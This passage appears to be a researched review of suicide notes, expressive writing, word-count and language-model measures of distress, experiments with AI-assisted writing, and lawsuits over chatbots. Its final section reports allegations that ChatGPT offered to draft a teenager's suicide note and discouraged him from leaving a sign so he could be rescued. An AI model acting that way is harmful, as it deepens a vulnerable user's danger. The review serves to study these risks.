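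Gotti and colleagues found no distinct profile of people who leave notes. Of 16 studies that looked at earlier suicide attempts, three found them more common among note writers, two found them less common, and the rest found no significant difference. Gotti and colleagues suggest that circumstances may matter more, because writing a note takes time and some ability to organise one's thoughts, which a person in a sudden or confused crisis may lack. None of the studies tested this. Gotti and colleagues also warn clinicians not to feel reassured when there is no note.

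These percentages don't measure how dangerous it is to write a note, because they cover only people who died. Suppose that 15 people in a population of 100,000 die by suicide in a year and that 30% of them, or between four and five, leave a note. If 45 people in that population wrote notes during the year, about one writer in ten died. If 4,500 did, about one in a thousand died. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because notes that people tear up or delete are rarely recorded.

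One study in the review covered 657 living US soldiers and marines with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, 112 of whom had written a suicide note. Those who had written a note were more likely to have attempted suicide during an episode of suicidal thoughts, and their attempts were more dangerous. This is good evidence that a note is a warning sign in such a group. But according to the quality ratings by Gotti and colleagues, the researchers did not measure note writing before the attempts, so the study could not properly test whether writing a note predicts an attempt.

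### Poets and people who write about surviving

A poet's work gives researchers more writing to study than a single suicide note. In *Word Use in the Poetry of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Poets* (2001), Stirman and Pennebaker compared the words in about 300 poems by nine poets who died by suicide and nine who did not. Those who died by suicide used more words for the self, such as "I", and fewer for a group, such as "we", which Stirman and Pennebaker interpreted as a sign of detachment from other people.

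That interpretation is plausible, but 18 poets are a small sample, and the comparison can't show how writing affected any of them. A poet who already felt cut off from others might have written "I" more often for that reason. Writing poetry might have deepened the isolation or helped the poet live longer. To find out, we would need to know how the same person would have fared without writing.

Research on published accounts of surviving a suicidal crisis has mostly concerned readers, although the people who publish them seem to be encouraging counterexamples. *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2010) found that Austrian press reports about people who had considered suicide without acting on it were associated with lower suicide rates. This doesn't show whether telling the story helped the person who told it.

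Online posts give a less hopeful picture. Carey and colleagues describe research on Reddit users who wrote that picturing suicide had at first brought relief but later became intrusive and hard to control. Neither kind of writer is typical. Survival stories come only from people who lived, and many of them may have waited until they felt better before writing. People who post about intrusive images may do so because they are still struggling.

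### Practice, signal or postponement

These findings could mean that writing a suicide note is practice for the act. The most direct support comes from the interviews by Brüdern and colleagues, in which people said that preparations, including farewell letters, gave them a sense of control but also strengthened their urge to act. But all 12 had ended up in hospital, so the study would have missed anyone who wrote a letter, felt better and never needed treatment.

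The note could instead be a sign that the person has already decided. *Understanding for Prevention* covers roughly 105 notes described in forensic reports. About 39% included a farewell, 27% an explanation, and 16% instructions or requests, for example about belongings. Someone settling practical matters may well have stopped deliberating. But all these notes came from people who died, and a person who later changed their mind might have written much the same farewell.

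Writing might also postpone the act. Crane and colleagues mention interviews with ten patients in which the thought of suicide consoled people somewhat and helped them go on living. A suicide note kept in a drawer could similarly reassure the writer that the option remains and that they needn't act tonight. The strongest urge might also pass while the person is writing. No study has tested this directly, and forensic records would not include the people it helped.

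The results for soldiers and marines fit all three explanations. Note writers might have made more attempts because writing prepared them to act, or because they had already decided to act when they wrote. Or the people in the greatest danger might have written letters to keep themselves from acting, which might not always have worked. Researchers can adjust for how severe someone's suicidal thoughts were, but a questionnaire score won't capture everything that leads a person both to write a note and to attempt suicide.

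The same letter might get someone through the night and make an attempt easier a month later, much as suicidal thoughts gave the hospital patients short-term relief while their crises grew worse. The interpretation that writing postpones an attempt most favours letting a distressed person write, but it gives little support to co-writing. If the benefit comes from spending an hour finding the words, a chatbot that produces the letter in seconds would remove that benefit.

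## What the text itself reveals about whether writing is helping

A chatbot can judge whether writing is helping someone only from the conversation, so it would be very useful if people who benefit from writing used different words from people who don't. Psychologists have looked for such differences since the early 1990s, mostly in essays by students and medical patients, not in farewell letters.

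### Counting words

Pennebaker first had people read and rate essays from writing experiments. The raters found the essays of those who benefited "smarter" and "more thoughtful", but they didn't agree with one another well enough for this to be a usable measure. In 1991 Pennebaker therefore created a computer program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Groups of judges had sorted about 2,000 words and word stems into several dozen categories, such as negative emotion ("angry"), cause ("because") and insight ("realize"). The program looks up every word of an essay in this dictionary and calculates the percentage of words in each category.

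LIWC always gives the same count for the same essay, but it doesn't account for context. It counts one causal word in both "He left because he was tired" and "He left because I'm worthless."

Using this program, Pennebaker and his colleagues analysed six studies. Their main result was that people whose health improved used more causal and insight words from one session to the next, so a single essay full of "because" and "realize" is no evidence either way. People who used more positive emotion words also had better health later. A moderate number of negative emotion words went with better health than very many or very few.

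Castiglioni, Caldiroli and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Predictors of Psychological Adjustment in Healthcare Workers during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found much the same in Italy. They randomly assigned 135 hospital workers to write about their work on three days, either exploring their feelings or keeping to the facts. Among those who explored their feelings, people whose use of causal and insight words increased more also improved more in depression and PTSD symptoms. Depression also improved more in people who cut down on "I", "me" and "my", and PTSD symptoms improved more in people who came to mention death less. But the follow-up was only a week after the writing, and a better week at work could have changed both the words and the symptoms.

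Other results are less encouraging. *Expressive writing for high-risk drug dependent patients in a primary care clinic* (Baikie, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2006) cites five studies in which a rise in these words went with better physical health and three in which it didn't. The link was more consistent in healthy people than in patients. In the paper's own pilot study, at a Sydney clinic, a rise went with worsening depression (r = .59). But only 14 of the 53 participants finished, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about .1 to .85.

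*Evaluating the Pennebaker Paradigm with Bereaved Emerging Adults* (Collison, 2016) gives a stronger reason for doubt. Collison analysed essays by 69 college students who had named a death as their traumatic event. Those assigned to expressive writing used more insight words than the control writers (3.2% of all words, compared with 1.1%) and more causal words (1.7%, compared with 1.0%). A month later, however, their trauma symptoms had fallen by about as much as the control group's (15.6 points, compared with 14.7). Among the expressive writers, those whose use of insight words rose most tended to have smaller improvements in trauma symptoms (r = .43, with 26 students).

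So a high count of causal words may show only that someone followed the instructions. A chatbot that keeps asking "Why do you think that happened?" will probably get more of them too. Counts of emotion words have the same problem. *Expressive writing as a therapeutic intervention for people with advanced disease*, a systematic review, describes a study in which the task prompted patients to express themselves in emotional words, and they used more of them than the controls did.

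A flat, factual text also isn't a sign that writing is failing. In *The mediating effect of cognitive and emotional processing on PTSD and depression*, a study of women who had survived partner violence, even those who wrote only facts about their experiences had fewer PTSD symptoms afterwards. They might have improved without writing, but a reader could not have told from their plain prose how they were doing.

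A person's words are somewhat better at indicating how unwell they are than whether writing is helping them. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between language features and PTSD symptoms*, pooled 12 studies and found that people with more severe symptoms used more words about death, more angry words and more negative emotion words. They found no such link for causal words, insight words or "I". Robertson (2025), in *The Effects of Expressive Writing and Benefit-Focused Writing on Symptoms of Depression*, reports that expressive writing reduced students' anxiety, but also that a more negative tone went with more anxiety. A program that treated negative tone as a sign of harm could therefore have flagged an exercise that was helping.

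### Shifting pronouns

A second marker is how much a writer's pronouns change from day to day. In *The secret life of pronouns*, Campbell and Pennebaker (2003) reanalysed essays by 74 first-year students, 50 older students and 59 prisoners. They used latent semantic analysis, which measures how similar two texts are based on which words tend to occur together. People who varied their common words more when writing about traumatic memories, especially their personal pronouns, did better on a measure based on doctor visits. One interpretation is that someone who moves between "I", "he" and "we" is looking at the event from several sides.

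Baikie and colleagues used a simpler measure. If p₁ to p₄ are the percentages of first-person words on four days, flexibility is (|p₁ − p₂| + |p₂ − p₃| + |p₃ − p₄|)/3. Someone who goes from 12% to 8%, then 11%, then 9% scores 3. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it doesn't capture the direction of change, so a person who gradually writes less about themselves can get the same score as one who gradually writes more.

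In the Sydney pilot, anxiety fell more in people whose pronoun use changed more between essays (r = −.78), but the links with depression and stress weren't statistically significant. Collison found no link with any outcome. On Collison's scale, where 1 means no change in pronoun use, both groups averaged 0.99. Pronoun use varied so little between essays that the study had little chance of finding a link.

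Telling writers which pronouns to use may not help them. Students whom Giovanetti and colleagues told to write about themselves as "he" or "she" ended up with more depressive symptoms than those who wrote as "I". But each student was assigned a single perspective, so the experiment didn't test shifting between several.

### The heart-attack trial

If writing works because people use the right words, researchers should be able to show that writing changes people's words and that this change improves their health. Hevey and Wilczkiewicz (2014) claim to show both in *Changes in language use mediate expressive writing's benefits*. They randomly assigned 121 patients leaving hospital after a heart attack to write at home for 20 minutes on three days. One group wrote expressively about the heart attack, and the other described their daily activities in the year before it.

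Three months later, 89 patients were still taking part. The expressive writers reported a quality of life 0.42 standard deviations higher than the controls did, but the two groups did not differ in depression or anxiety. Within the expressive group, quality of life improved more in patients whose use of positive emotion words had increased more between the first and third essays (r = .37). The same was true of words for thinking and explaining (r = .32).

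These two correlations are the entire mediation analysis. They come from 41 patients who had all done the same kind of writing, and they don't show how much of the 0.42 is due to the change in words. A patient whose heart was recovering well might have written more cheerfully by the third day and also felt better three months later, even if the writing did nothing. The estimates are also imprecise, since the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from about .01 to .57. Because Hevey and Wilczkiewicz excluded anyone with a history of psychiatric illness, we can learn little from their results about people in despair.

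### Rating the whole story

Language models can now assess how a text is organised, which a word count misses. *Multi-Level Narrative Evaluation Outperforms Lexical Features for Mental Health* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of analysing 830 Chinese texts from six therapeutic writing programmes. The writers were aged 9 to 50 and included primary school pupils, earthquake survivors and users of an online medical platform. All had completed questionnaires or interviews about depression, anxiety or trauma, and the researchers tried to predict the results from the texts.

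The first method was a Chinese version of LIWC. The second measured semantic coherence. A language model turned each sentence into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, and a program calculated how similar each sentence was to the next and to the text as a whole. For the third, GPT-4o rated each text against fixed criteria and cited passages in support. Some criteria concerned structure, such as whether the story set the scene, explained why the events mattered and reached a resolution. Others were clinical, such as how distorted the writer's reasoning seemed and how much distress the text expressed.

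| Information used | Depression (R²) | Anxiety (R²) | Trauma (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender only | 0.311 | 0.130 | 0.567 |
| Word counts only | 0.207 | 0.140 | 0.617 |
| Semantic coherence only | −0.014 | −0.034 | 0.484 |
| Story ratings only | 0.295 | 0.204 | 0.692 |
| All of these | 0.332 | 0.235 | 0.676 |

R² is the share of the variation in people's scores that a method predicts. An R² of zero means the method does no better than guessing the average for everyone. AUC measures how well a method ranks people by severity, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

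The story ratings clearly did better than the word counts, and semantic coherence was useless by itself. For depression, though, the ratings did slightly worse than age and gender, which require no text. Adding all three kinds of text analysis to age and gender raised R² only from 0.311 to 0.332, much less than the variation between test runs. The text added more for anxiety and trauma. Ma and colleagues point out that age partly reflects which programme someone took part in, so even the figure for age and gender may not hold elsewhere.

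The model's ratings of distorted reasoning and expressed distress contributed most to the predictions. The distress rating comes close to restating what people say about how they feel. Texts with a clear resolution tended to come from people with milder symptoms, but Ma and colleagues haven't yet checked the model's ratings against those of human experts.

The study compared one text per person with the severity of that person's symptoms, so it can't show whether anyone's writing became more organised or whether writing made them feel better. Someone who writes a badly organised text might still benefit greatly from writing, and a coherent farewell letter might get a high rating.

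### Classifying suicide risk

Programs that classify suicide risk also learn mostly from labels of severity. For the CLPsych 2019 shared task, a competition in which research teams test their programs on the same data, Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues used posts by people who had written in a Reddit forum about suicide. Readers had rated each person's risk from the posts as none, low, moderate or severe. The best program had a macro-F1 score of just under 0.5, where 1 is perfect. For each risk level, this score combines the share of people assigned to that level who belonged there with the share of people belonging there whom the program found, and then averages the results over the four levels.

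Even a perfect score would only mean that the program's output matched the readers' labels. Those labels don't record who later attempted suicide, let alone whether posting made an attempt more or less likely.

The 2022 competition, which Tsakalidis and colleagues describe in *Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task*, came closer to the question by looking at change over time. Annotators read a series of one person's posts and marked sudden shifts in mood, called switches, and gradual ones, called escalations. Comparing someone's posts with their own earlier ones makes sense because some people always write bleakly. But both labels cover improvement as well as decline, and neither identifies the cause. Someone's mood might lift because they wrote about a problem or because the problem went away.

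Studies of suicide notes have more reliable labels, since investigators know that the writers died. In *Suicide Note Classification Using Natural Language Processing* (2010), Pestian and colleagues used 33 genuine notes and 33 that healthy people had written on request. The best of nine programs classified 78% of the notes correctly, compared with 63% for mental health professionals and 49% for psychiatric trainees, which is about what guessing would achieve. With only 66 notes, the program's figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Genuine notes also made up half the sample, a far higher share than a chatbot would encounter.

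A chatbot would also have to make a different comparison, distinguishing someone about to attempt suicide from a novelist, a survivor looking back, or a distressed person who will put the letter in a drawer. The healthy volunteers were none of these. Signs of real despair may distinguish genuine notes from the volunteers', but the distressed person's letter would show them too. Details such as names and unpaid bills may also distinguish genuine notes, since a volunteer has no reason to invent them.

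### Two invented journals

To see what these measures detect in a milder case, suppose two people each keep a journal for three days after a brother forgets their birthday.

| Day | First journal | Second journal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | My brother forgot my birthday. I waited in the kitchen until ten. I was angry and I didn't ring him. | My brother forgot my birthday. I waited in the kitchen until ten. I was angry and I didn't ring him. |
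| 2 | I think I was angry because I had told everyone he was coming. He has just started working nights, and he sounded tired last week. | I was angry all day again. He forgot because I don't matter to him. I think I never really have. |
| 3 | I realise we both stopped ringing after Mum moved. The birthday hurt because it reminded me of that. We could start again with Sundays. | I'm still angry. He forgot my birthday because I don't matter. I know I should ring. I realise I won't. |

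The first journal becomes more connected. Its second entry brings in the brother's circumstances, and its third makes the birthday part of a longer story and suggests something to do next. In the second journal, the writer finds one explanation and repeats it, which looks more like brooding.

We can count the words by hand, taking "because", "think", "know" and "realise" as the causal and insight words.

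| Share of words | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal and insight words, first journal | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Causal and insight words, second journal | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| "I", "me" and "my", first journal | 25% | 12% | 8% |
| "I", "me" and "my", second journal | 25% | 20% | 35% |

Causal and insight words, the best-known marker, rise more in the second journal, which suggests that the second writer is doing better. The second journal also scores higher for flexible pronouns, at 10 compared with about 8 for the first. Only the falling use of "I" favours the first journal. The example was built so that I-words and causal words give opposite results, and in longer entries they could easily give the same one, but it shows how counts can mislead when a person keeps giving the same painful reason. Someone rating the stories as a whole would probably notice that only the first one moves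 on.

On day 1 the entries are identical, so no method could tell the writers apart. A later entry alone wouldn't reliably distinguish them either, because word use also depends on the subject. In *My Sadness*, healthy people used more words for thinking and explaining when they wrote about a bad event than when they wrote about a good one during the same visit. An entry about a quarrel might therefore score higher than one about a picnic even if the writer hadn't changed. In a dissertation on grief, Stolove tried to account for this by measuring whether bereaved people's words suited the particular task.

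Three entries show the direction of change, but not whether the writing caused it. The first writer may have had a friendly call from the brother on the second day, and the second may call him on the fourth. *Reminiscence and grief resolution through online journalling* describes 96 bereaved adults who kept an online journal for a week and rated their grief at the start, after a week and after a month. The researchers could compare what people wrote with how their grief changed, but because everyone kept a journal, they couldn't tell how much of the change was due to journalling.

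All these measures also depend on the words being the writer's own. If a chatbot had suggested "The birthday hurt because it reminded me of that", the third entry would look just as connected whether the writer accepted the sentence because it was true or because it sounded good.

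## Experiments in which a person or an AI helps with the writing

In the standard exercise that Pennebaker described, nobody responds to the writer, so most evidence on therapeutic writing comes from people who wrote without help. Help might make the writing more beneficial, since a good question can get a person started or turn them to a part of the event they had left out, but it might also reduce the benefit if people gain from the effort of working out what to say. To find out, researchers need to compare people who write with help and people who do the same writing without it. Most of the AI experiments below lack that second group.

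### A therapist who joins in

A trial published in 2014 did have an unassisted group, and its results were discouraging for live help. The researchers recruited 163 young adults who were still troubled by a stressful experience. Everyone wrote on a computer for 30 minutes on three occasions, in one of four randomly assigned groups:

- One group did ordinary expressive writing without guidance.
- One received individual guidance from a therapist before the sessions.
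- One received guidance from a therapist during the sessions, through instant messages.
- One did control writing about how they used their time.

Six weeks later, people who had received live guidance were doing worse than the other groups on several measures, and those who had received advance guidance also had some poorer outcomes. The researchers had expected guidance to help. People low in agreeableness, low in extraversion or high in conscientiousness responded worst to guidance. But the researchers tested five personality traits in groups of about 40, so these personality results are worth studying further but are not a basis for deciding whom a chatbot should let write without guidance.

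Even the main result is less certain than it seems. A 2010 doctoral dissertation, apparently an earlier analysis of the same trial, concluded that the groups were generally equivalent. Symptoms fell in every group, including the control group. About 38 people per group returned for the follow-up, so a difference between two groups had to be around 0.45 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. With so few people, the choice of measure or statistical adjustment can determine whether a difference appears.

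In the dissertation, people who exchanged messages with a therapist wrote less and reacted less emotionally to the sessions, which suggests why live guidance might interfere. Reading and answering messages takes up writing time, and some people may hold back when they know someone is following along. At the follow-up, participants still considered the versions with feedback the most credible.

In written exposure therapy, by contrast, the therapist returns only after the patient has finished writing, according to a description on the website Good Medicine. Feedback may help between periods of writing but interfere during them, although this doesn't easily explain the poorer outcomes after advance guidance. A chatbot gives something close to live guidance if the person types one line at a time, but comments on a finished text if the person writes for half an hour before pressing "send".

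### Automated replies and AI guidance

Sekizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, isolated the effect of automated replies unusually well. They randomly assigned 1,187 Japanese adults to a six-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy with automated feedback, the same course without it, or a waiting list. Each week, participants filled in a thought record, a form for writing down a situation, the thoughts and feelings it set off, and other ways of seeing it.

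In the feedback version, software compared the entries with 28,718 earlier records. An animated character then offered sympathy or suggested how to improve an entry, for instance if someone had written a feeling where a thought belonged. In the other version, the character gave only neutral replies such as "Uh-huh".

Feedback raised the odds of taking part in a given week by 23%, but depression scores did not differ significantly between the groups after the course or three months later. The study by So and colleagues could have missed a small benefit. They planned to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which by the usual calculation requires about 1,570 people per group, but they had fewer than 400.

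They also found that people who received a sympathetic reply in the first week were far more likely to complete an exercise in every later week. But the character could reply sympathetically only to people who had written something, and those who skipped the first exercise probably tended to skip later ones too. The trial excluded anyone with severe suicidal ideation, and the software was much simpler than a current chatbot.

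AI guidance looks far more effective in *AI-Enhanced Versus Clinician-Guided Expressive Writing* (2026), a trial with 120 cancer survivors. For four weeks, one group did expressive writing with AI support, another did it with a clinician's guidance, and a third received usual care.

| Outcome | AI-supported writing compared with usual care | Clinician-guided writing compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
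| Depression | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Anxiety | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The effect of 0.92 on depression is about six times the average for expressive writing in Frattaroli's meta-analysis. But the comparison with usual care favors the intervention, because usual care involved no writing exercise. People who wrote alone might have gained nearly as much.

The trial also doesn't show that AI was as good as a clinician. With about 37 people finishing in each group, it could have missed a difference of almost half a standard deviation. The clinicians did clearly better on fear that the cancer would progress, by 0.62 standard deviations. In interviews, participants valued the AI for being accessible and carrying less stigma, and the clinicians for their empathy.

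*Digital Journaling Enables Privacy-Preserving Behavioral Phenotyping and Real-time Risk Monitoring at Scale* (Milham, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports a third trial, of a journaling app that instead uses AI to check entries for signs of distress or of planning to harm oneself or others. Among 507 young adults with mild to moderate symptoms, journaling reduced anxiety by 0.16 to 0.19 standard deviations compared with the control group, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. This is about what we would expect from older trials of writing without AI.

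High-risk entries were most likely late at night and overnight, and they tended to follow a sustained period of low mood and energy. A person writing at those hours may have no one else to ask for help with the writing.

### Questions compared with ready-made sentences

Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, compared scaffolding directly with co-writing. They had 401 adults write for at least 15 minutes, either a letter thanking someone or a reflection on things they were grateful for. Both kinds of help came from the model GPT-4o, under the name "Ami":

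- With scaffolding, Ami asked an open question in a side panel when the writer had paused for 20 seconds or asked for inspiration. One question was how a friendship had influenced the writer's experience of a hobby.
- With co-writing, Ami suggested the next words after a pause of about one second, and the writer could press a key to accept them. When someone had typed the opening of a letter to "Baba", it suggested thanking him for always being there. Writers could also ask for advice in the side panel.

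Life satisfaction, gratitude and positive feelings rose overall, whichever kind of help people received. Negative feelings rose too. The two kinds of help differed mainly in how they changed the balance between positive and negative feelings, measured on a scale from −24 to 24.

| Measure | Scaffolding | Co-writing |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the balance of feelings | −0.46 to 0.00 | +0.83 to +1.55 |
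| Said the help made them think more deeply | 12% | 2% |
| Said it interrupted their train of thought | 6% | 13% |
| Raised concerns about authenticity or voice | 5% | 10% |
| Said the help was missing or broken | 16% | 11% |

Co-writing therefore had an advantage of about 1.4 points, which is small on a 48-point range. The difference was statistically significant (p = .007) and would remain so after a strict correction for the six outcomes tested. Participants also found co-writing more pleasant and easier to use. When participants divided credit for the text between "me" and "AI", those with scaffolding gave themselves a larger share, but a separate questionnaire on ownership showed no difference.

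The AI's sentences may not have caused the improvement in people's mood. On average, writers accepted only 12% of the suggestions in letters and 18% in reflections, and those who accepted more did not gain more in well-being. One participant mostly ignored the suggested text but found that it helped them keep thinking. Co-writing may have been more enjoyable, or scaffolding may have worked less well because Ami often failed to appear. The two versions also differed in timing and presentation, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to who supplied the words.

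People who accepted more suggestions felt less ownership of the text (ρ = −.43, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) and less control over it. Using the AI's words may have caused this, or people who cared less about the task may have both accepted more suggestions and felt less attached to the result.

Bui and colleagues also had another model rate how much each text disclosed, and found no difference between the kinds of help. A difference would have been hard to detect, because texts in both groups averaged about 2.9 out of 3 for personal information and at least 2.7 for feelings. The model rated the final text, so in the co-writing group a heartfelt phrase could have counted as disclosure even if Ami had written it.

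The experiment had no unassisted group, so it can't show whether either kind of help was better than none. It also measured mood only straight after one session, in people who weren't recruited for being distressed and who were writing about something good. A suggested sentence of thanks may be a little bland but is unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas a suggested sentence in a letter about wanting to die could do harm.

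### Journaling systems and unsent messages

Designers have built many other AI tools for personal writing. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviews 45 tools that help people track or reflect on their emotions. Thirteen are journaling systems, and five of those guide the writing. Park, Cho and colleagues (2025) write in *NoRe* that MindfulDiary helps psychiatric patients recall and describe past emotions through dialogue, and gives clinicians a better understanding of the patients' condition. MindScape supports daily journaling and tracks the writer's emotional state. DiaryMate uses a language model to help write the journal.

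Much of the research on such tools examines whether people use them and what they think of them, rather than whether their health improves. Park and colleagues' system, for example, turns journal entries into music. Fifteen people used it for a week, produced 50 entries and said that the music helped them reflect and remember their days. These results could help a designer decide whether to develop the idea further. But nobody kept a journal without the music for comparison, and even with that comparison, a week with 15 volunteers would reveal little about depression.

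Unsent letters have received less attention than journals, although they are closer to what a distressed person might ask a chatbot to help write, such as a letter to a sister. For *The Words That Can't Be Shared* (2026), Yin and Xiao interviewed 20 people who had written messages, usually in a phone's notes app, and decided not to send them. They wrote in moments of anger, guilt or longing. Some wanted to understand a feeling or let it go, others wanted to hold on to it, and some were practising what they might say to the other person.

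Yin and Xiao found that writing an unsent message made people pause and think about themselves and the relationship. They then showed participants nine versions of a notes app to explore how its design might change the experience. Neither part of the study measured whether unsent messages improve mental health. People who wrote such a message but then sent it and regretted it would also have had less reason to volunteer.

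If the benefit comes from the pause, a chatbot would shorten it by supplying a complete letter to an ex-husband and lengthen it by asking what the writer most wants him to understand. This is an inference from interviews, but an experiment could test it by giving some people a letter immediately and others the same letter after they had tried to write it themselves.

### When AI makes sense of the event for the writer

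Help could harm the writer by doing the work that makes writing useful. *Reflective Motion and a Physical Canvas* (2026), a study of journaling in virtual reality, raises this concern about systems that use AI to interpret people's experiences, because they remove a human step in self-understanding.

In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience in response to a prompt adapted from expressive writing. GPT-4o then rewrote each account using cognitive reframing, a technique for replacing a harsh interpretation with a more balanced one. It might, for example, turn a sentence about being a complete failure for missing a deadline into one about a setback and a chance to learn.

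Most participants had fewer negative feelings after reading the new version. They also felt it was less their own and less true to who they were at the time, though closer to the person they wanted to be. Some saw the AI as a mirror that confirmed what they felt, others as a second self that could motivate or alienate them, and others as an outsider giving advice.

The drop in negative feelings is hard to interpret because everyone received a rewrite. People often feel worse just after writing about something stressful, and some of that distress would have worn off anyway. But Yang and colleagues also cite research in which reframings by language models reduced negative emotions more than reframings by people did, even when readers knew an AI had written them. A well-chosen reinterpretation can very likely comfort someone for a few minutes.

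The comfort may be more likely to last when the person does more of the work. In one trial, instructions encouraged some writers to accept and openly explore their emotions. Two weeks later, these writers were less depressed than people who did ordinary expressive writing or control writing, but only among those who wrote longer essays. Length is a rough sign of effort, and people who write at length may differ in other ways. Still, the result fits the idea that engagement matters, as does the finding that people wrote less when a therapist was sending them messages.

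There is fair evidence that people feel less ownership of a text when an AI supplies more of it. These studies did not test whether losing ownership makes people worse off weeks later. Bui and colleagues' results are some evidence against immediate harm, since the co-writing group ended the session in a slightly better mood. A suggested first sentence might even make writing possible for someone too exhausted to begin.

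### When AI agrees with despair

An AI could also do harm by accepting a hopeless interpretation and adding to it. In the second of the two invented journals, the writer decides that a brother forgot their birthday "because I don't matter to him". If the writer began another entry with "He forgot because", a co-writing tool that matches the earlier entries might finish the sentence with the same painful reason, perhaps more eloquently. That would give the writer outside support for the interpretation.

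A comment from the gratitude experiment hints that this could happen. A participant writing a letter said approvingly that "the ai seemed to follow the emotion of my text". An AI that adds thanks to a thank-you letter in this way could add despair to a despairing one. Bui and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, which suggests that an AI's proposed wording can influence what people believe as well as what they write.

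Scaffolding can also encourage rumination. The question "When did you first realise you didn't matter to him?" lets the writer answer entirely in their own words, but it assumes that they didn't matter to him and prompts them to look for more evidence. Asking "What else was happening in his life that week?" allows for other explanations.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, in which people wrote about a stressful event and then received a sympathetic reply, an admiring reply or no reply. The sympathetic reply said that the event must have been intense and that the sender had been through something similar. The admiring reply praised how the writer had dealt with the event and said that the writer would know better how to handle such an event in future. Among people who had just explored their deepest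 emotions, negative feelings averaged 1.64 on a five-point scale after the admiring reply, 2.35 after the sympathetic reply and 2.19 with no reply.

Participants rated the two replies equally appropriate, pleasant and supportive, but felt slightly closer to the person who had supposedly sent the sympathetic one. Here too, their ratings were unrelated to how they felt afterwards.

But the experiment is only weak evidence that agreement causes harm. People who got the sympathetic reply did no worse than those who got no reply, to within the margin of error. Only 54 people did the emotional writing, divided among the three conditions, and the overall pattern narrowly lost statistical significance after adjusting for how serious their topics were (p = .059). The more effective reply also contained praise, which might have helped even without a new perspective. And each person received only one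 message of a few lines, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a chatbot agreeing with someone for hours.

A model can also sympathize without endorsing a hopeless conclusion. For example, it can say that being forgotten hurts without agreeing that the person doesn't matter. In *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 Afghan women to chat with GPT-4 instructed to be empathetic, non-judgmental and sensitive to trauma, to chat with ordinary GPT-4, or to wait. They concluded that the supportive instructions shaped the therapeutic results more than the model itself did. This was a small pilot study of conversation rather than writing, but it is a reason not to treat warmth as the problem.

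A model that challenges every bleak sentence may end up interpreting the event for the writer, as in Yang and colleagues' study, but a model that leaves the interpretation to the writer may let a hopeless one go unchallenged. A possible compromise is to leave the person's text as it is and offer another perspective in a separate reply, as in the experiment with anonymous messages. The person can then reject that perspective without having to remove it from their own account.

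No experiment has tested that compromise with people who want help writing about their own death. These experiments also don't cover the most extreme kind of co-writing, in which the helper drafts a complete farewell letter. Plaintiffs in some lawsuits allege that chatbots offered to do this.

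## Court cases and chat logs from deployed chatbots

In the best-known case of a chatbot allegedly offering to write a suicide note, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. In two later lawsuits against OpenAI, ChatGPT allegedly turned a children's book into a farewell text and helped a boy schedule posts to appear after his death. The complaints give only the plaintiffs' accounts, and no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to any of these deaths.

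### The offer to draft a note

Raine started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, according to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which updates the suit his parents brought in August 2025. Within months he was telling it about his anxiety. He wrote that when the anxiety got bad, he found it calming to know he could end his life. ChatGPT allegedly replied that many people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". The results from Crane and colleagues suggest that taking comfort in this thought is not a sign that a person is safe.

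According to the complaint, Raine told ChatGPT five days before he died that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT allegedly replied that this didn't mean he owed them survival, then offered to write the first draft of his suicide note. The complaint's summary of the exchange does not describe a finished draft.

By then, the complaint says, Raine had uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts, and ChatGPT had continued the conversation. He also wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to, and suggested making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". If the complaint is accurate, that response may be more serious than the offer to draft a note, because he was describing a way to be rescued. The Los Angeles Times (2025) quotes the parents'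 argument that a trusted person might have responded with concern and encouraged him to get professional help.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it.

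Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the family's original complaint counted more than 200 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT. Both sides' numbers could be right, and some messages may appear in both counts, since a reply that gives a suicide hotline number also mentions suicide. Neither count shows what ChatGPT said when it mattered most. The mentions of suicide could all be attempts to help, but even a hundred referrals wouldn't make up for an offer to draft a suicide note.

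The complaint also says that Raine's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, after OpenAI relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide in February. The rule change might have led him to use the chatbot more, but a teenager whose crisis was getting worse might have written more often under any rules.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge who is right without the full transcripts. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used selected portions of the chats, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision about what to make public.

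### The rewritten children's book

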